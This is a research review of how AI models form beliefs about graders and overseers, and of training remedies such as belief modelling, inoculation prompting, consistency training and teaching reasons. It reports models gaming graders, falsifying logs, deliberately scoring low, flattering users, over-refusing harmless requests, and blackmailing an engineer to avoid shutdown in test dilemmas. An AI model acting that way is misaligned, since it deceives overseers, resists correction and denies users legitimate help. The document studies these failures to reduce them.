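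Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that they were thinking about a grader. Comments on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a post about Højmark and colleagues' work, quote the results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Most of the time, the models seemed to believe only passively that somebody would grade them, though in some cases they seemed to act deliberately to satisfy the grader. When the researchers suppressed the internal signals of this belief, the models' training scores fell, but their behaviour changed mainly in style and presentation, and serious misbehaviour did not noticeably increase.

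This is some reassurance that the models' good behaviour didn't depend on thinking about a grader. But suppressing a model's belief that it is being graded is a different experiment from giving it a false belief about what earns a high score, which is what changed the o3 checkpoint's honesty so much.

A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to why it acts. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but acted to suit it in 39% to 42%. Remarks about the grader were about as common early in training as late, so anyone who relied on them would have missed the growth that the contrastive method found. Højmark and colleagues could also rarely tell which written thought, if any, caused the model's action, because the reasoning was often long and moved back and forth between theories about what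 the task was testing.

A model's silence about a grader is also poor evidence that it isn't thinking about one. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

Comparisons between the late o3 checkpoint and the released model leave the same doubt:

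| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misbehaviour, late checkpoint | Misbehaviour, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring low | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Metagaming and misbehaviour fell together in one test and rose together in the other, as we would expect if the reasoning caused the behaviour. But the released model had also had alignment training, which could have changed each separately. In the log test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the model stopped reasoning about its graders or only stopped writing that reasoning down.

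## What reduces the errors or the harm they do?

A model's mistaken belief about an overseer does less harm if it is corrected or if the model's behaviour depends less on it. HopTrace helps models follow a nested chain of beliefs, and step-by-step questions help people do so, but neither can reveal what a real overseer has read. Some other remedies focus on the overseer, because developers train models on feedback from people who may be wrong about what a model did or can do. The rest change how developers train the model.

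### Feedback from a mistaken evaluator

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it had grasped a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to have grasped it, so people gave it good ratings and training rewarded the wrong behaviour.

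Lang and Forré propose crediting each rating to what the evaluator thought had happened. A developer who knew about the illusion would then learn that people like grasping, not that they like a hand in front of a ball. The theory treats behaviour as a set of features, such as "the code works" or "the code has a security flaw", and assumes that the evaluator gives each feature a value:

true worth = sum of (amount of each feature present × its value)

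feedback = sum of (amount the evaluator believes is present × its value)

One of their examples concerns a security flaw that a reviewer misses. Here is a shorter version with invented numbers, in which Dana gives 3 points for working code and takes off 4 for a flaw:

| Code sample | What it contains | What Dana believes it contains | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Working code | Working code | 3 |
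| Hidden flaw | Working code and a flaw | Working code | 3 |
| Obvious flaw | Working code and a flaw | Working code and a flaw | −1 |

Suppose a developer has only Dana's ratings for the clean code and the code with the hidden flaw. If the developer assumes that she saw the flaw, the ratings suggest that flaws don't matter to her. If the developer knows that she missed it, the ratings are no evidence of how she values flaws. They are consistent with any value, including a positive one that would reward a model for adding flaws.

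The rating for the obvious flaw lets the developer work out how much Dana dislikes flaws. Combining all three ratings with what she believed each time gives the right value, −4. If the developer ignores her beliefs, the ratings conflict, because two samples with the same contents got 3 and −1, and the best compromise is −2, half her real dislike of flaws. Dana's mistake therefore doesn't have to spoil her feedback, provided the developer knows about it and she notices a flaw in some other sample.

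But if training treats her ratings as accurate, a model that correctly predicts which flaws she will miss can get top ratings for flawed code.

### Belief model covering

Nobody has a full list of the features Dana cares about, or of what she believes about each piece of code. Lang and Forré show that a different description of her beliefs can be good enough if it "covers" the true one. A description covers the true one if, for every set of values the true one allows, it allows a set that gives every behaviour the same true worth and every observation the same rating.

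For example, Dana may think of code as more or less messy, while a developer's description tracks long lines and unclear names separately. The developer's description can still cover Dana's if messiness is a fixed weighted sum of the two, both in the code itself and in her beliefs about it. If the developer's description also leaves only one possible worth for each behaviour, the developer will get the right answer without knowing how Dana thinks.

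A more flexible description risks leaving more possibilities open. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a hand and a button on a grid of four squares. The evaluator wants the hand to press the button but sees the grid only from below, so she can't tell the top row from the bottom. She doesn't care how the scene is rotated or reflected, so for her there are only three arrangements: the hand is on the button, next to it or diagonally across from it.

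A covering description can list all 16 arrangements, as long as it gives equal value to arrangements that are rotations or reflections of each other. The feedback then determines every value. Without that restriction, the description could reward pressing in one arrangement and penalize it equally in the top-to-bottom mirror image. The evaluator can't tell the two arrangements apart, so the reward and penalty would cancel out in her feedback and nobody could rule them out.

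All of this is theoretical. Lang and Forré suggest building covering descriptions from the internal features of large AI models but do not test the idea. Their main results also assume that evaluators can give exact numerical ratings, although an appendix deals with choices between options.

### Changing what evaluators believe

Developers can also try to correct the evaluator's beliefs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies evaluators' beliefs about the ability of the system being trained. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of training models on people's preferences. A person comparing two routes for a self-driving car may prefer a short road along a cliff because they assume the car will drive perfectly. If the trained car drives clumsily, they should have preferred the longer route.

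In their experiment, some people watched a video of a simulated car driving safely, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster and a more cautious drive, both legal. People who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen safe driving. The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would prefer caution more strongly about 66% of the time, counting ties as half.

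The evidence is also fragile. The study had 259 participants, but the analysis used only 46 per group, and only the answers they were extremely confident in. Neither video group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The crash may also have made people more cautious in general, though their written comments suggest it did lower their opinion of the car.

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether an agent trains better when its raters have accurate beliefs about it. They simulated an agent crossing a grid with dangerous cliffs, and varied both how often it moved at random and how often the simulated raters assumed it did when they judged its routes. When the agent made no random moves, it earned an average of 7.9 points with raters who knew this and 1.7 to 3.5 with raters who expected random moves. When half its moves were random, it lost 7.4 points with accurate raters and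 8.5 with raters who expected none. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four rates tested. The exception was 10%, where the agent did better with raters who expected no random moves.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limits and showing them its current behaviour between rounds of training. They haven't tested whether this produces a better system when the raters are people.

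### What people think a model knows

Models can correct some of these beliefs by expressing the right amount of confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 122 people to read models' answers with explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability that the model had assigned to its answer, which the participants couldn't see.

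When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' own confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People's confidence in those answers was higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. That may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low.

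In a further experiment with 179 people, longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure" and "I am somewhat sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, readers' estimates were more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, perhaps because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

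The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, so the size of the gap may have changed. The remedy would still suit Dana's case. If the model writes in its note that it hasn't run the tests, she is less likely to be wrong about the fix, and the model no longer has to guess whether she knows the tests weren't run.

### Three changes to training

Researchers have tried at least three changes to training that could make a model wrong less often about its overseers or make its behavior depend less on what it believes about them.

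| Approach | What changes | Likely effect | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | Prompts openly ask for whatever the training data rewards | Less error about what training rewards | Older open models, mostly with 2 to 8 billion parameters |
| Consistency training | The model learns to answer alike with and without a cue | Less sensitivity to the cue | Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
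| Teaching reasons | Training examples explain why good conduct is good | Probably less sensitivity to what an observer wants | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 |

The "likely effect" column is an inference from how each method works, because none of the studies measured what the models believed about their graders. The effects could combine. Halving both the error in a belief and the sensitivity of behaviour to that belief would cut the error's effect on behaviour to about a quarter.

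### Saying openly what training rewards

Training examples sometimes reward behaviour that nobody wants. For instance, a model may be asked for a general solution to a coding problem but rewarded for a program that passes the one visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. The model could learn that people who ask for a solution care only about the test.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) changed the requests used in training rather than the answers. They told the model to write code that works only on the given test, then returned to ordinary requests after training. They hoped the model would learn to cheat when asked to, rather than on every coding problem.

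Researchers trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, entirely on cheating solutions. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model did better on ordinary requests after training than before. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write C# code, worked much less well, so the benefit didn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

The researchers also tested the method on sycophancy. They trained Gemma 2B on conversations in which users proposed correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model praised them and agreed. Because the users were always right in training, the model learned to agree even with wrong answers. It agreed with wrong answers less often when the training prompts said the user's solution was correct, since this gave it a reason to agree in those particular cases.

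Small changes in wording mattered a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Most instructions to praise the user failed to reduce false agreement, but they did reduce praise. This fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that agreement and praise are largely separate behaviours.

Inoculation prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to prevent more of it afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. This could be a problem for models with safety training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that inoculation prompts often failed to draw out harmful behaviour, possibly because the models refused. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play a villainous adviser.

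Inoculation doesn't remove the unwanted behaviour. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by Daniel Tan and colleagues, studied models trained on insecure code, which can make them malicious in general. The inoculated models behaved well by default, but a prompt as short as "You are evil" brought the malicious behaviour back. Prompts that only described the model as writing insecure code, or even secure code, also did so to some extent. An inoculated model could therefore still do harm by misreading an innocent prompt as a request to misbehave.

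Wichers and colleagues tested six models, and inoculation also made two of them more willing to misbehave when asked. They used only supervised training, in which a model copies example answers, so their results don't show whether inoculation works when a model learns by trying to earn reward, as o3 did in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues.

### Answering alike with and without a cue

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not a particular cue is present, without trying to correct the model's picture of the user. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) first had a model answer multiple-choice questions. They then added a sentence in which the user favoured a wrong option, and trained the model to give its original answer. A second version trained the model's internal activations, instead of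 its answers, to stay close to what they were without the added sentence.

The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong option on new questions.

| Model | Before training | After training on answers | After training on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
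| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The Gemma models gained around 10 to 15 points. Gemini, the strongest model tested, gained at most about 3, and the researchers tested it with its extended reasoning switched off. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by no more than 2.5 points. It was important to train each model on its own answers. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

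Training removed only part of the opinion's influence. In a separate experiment with Gemma 2 2B, the researchers replaced the model's activations on the prompt with those from a version of the prompt without the opinion. The model then avoided the wrong option 86% of the time, compared with 64% at best after training.

Users' suggestions were always wrong in both the sycophancy tests and the training examples, so a model might have learned to avoid whatever option the user favours. Such a model would score well on these tests but be worse at accepting a correct suggestion. The method also cannot fix an answer that was wrong in the first place.

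Irpan and colleagues also used consistency training against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play. After training on answers, Gemini complied with 2.9% of the jailbreaks in one test, down from 67.8%. But it also answered fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious, with the share falling from 98.1% to 73.1% in one test. The researchers expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would fix this. They also warn that models might learn to ignore too much of a prompt.

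### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

A model with its own reasons to behave well should depend less on guesses about who is watching. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested ways of teaching such reasons (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

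| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Examples of good conduct helped only a little when they gave few reasons for it. Examples in which the model advised users worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test, even though the model faced no dilemma itself. The quality of the advice was crucial. The misbehaviour rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

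Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In experiments with a smaller Claude model, the improvement from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results don't directly show that the models became less sensitive to observers, because the models may have become better at recognizing this kind of test. Anthropic published the dilemmas after collecting Sonnet 4's main training data, so the model could not have read about them, but it could still have suspected a test. The advice data also gave the best overall result in a broader audit, which makes test recognition a less likely explanation. Training directly on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so the improvement from that training may have been specific to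 the test.

A better check would give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, and test whether teaching reasons narrows the gap between the copies' behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model learning to exploit a grader when training rewards doing so. They have used these methods on every Claude model released since Opus 4.5, but they have no systematic evidence of how the effects change as models get stronger.

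### Some sensitivity is useful

A model that completely ignored its user's beliefs would be a poor assistant. Suppose Dana believes the billing program rounds to the nearest cent, when it rounds down. To explain why her totals are off, the model has to notice what she believes and start from there. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) describes research finding that models may not reliably acknowledge a user's incorrect beliefs.

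The model also has to accept correction. If Dana says the fix is wrong because she has just seen it charge a customer twice, that is good evidence and should change the model's answer. Careless consistency training could make a model stubborn, as suppressing sycophancy did in Shapira and colleagues' experiments.

Developers can limit this risk because they choose which cues consistency training teaches the model to ignore. They could train the model to ignore a bare "I'm sure it works" but not a report of a double charge. They could also include cases where the user is right, so the model can't succeed by always disagreeing.

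With overseers, too, only some of the model's behaviour should depend on what it thinks they believe. The model can reasonably leave out details it thinks Dana already knows, and explain more if it thinks she is new to the project. But it should tell her that it hasn't run the tests, whether or not it expects her to check.
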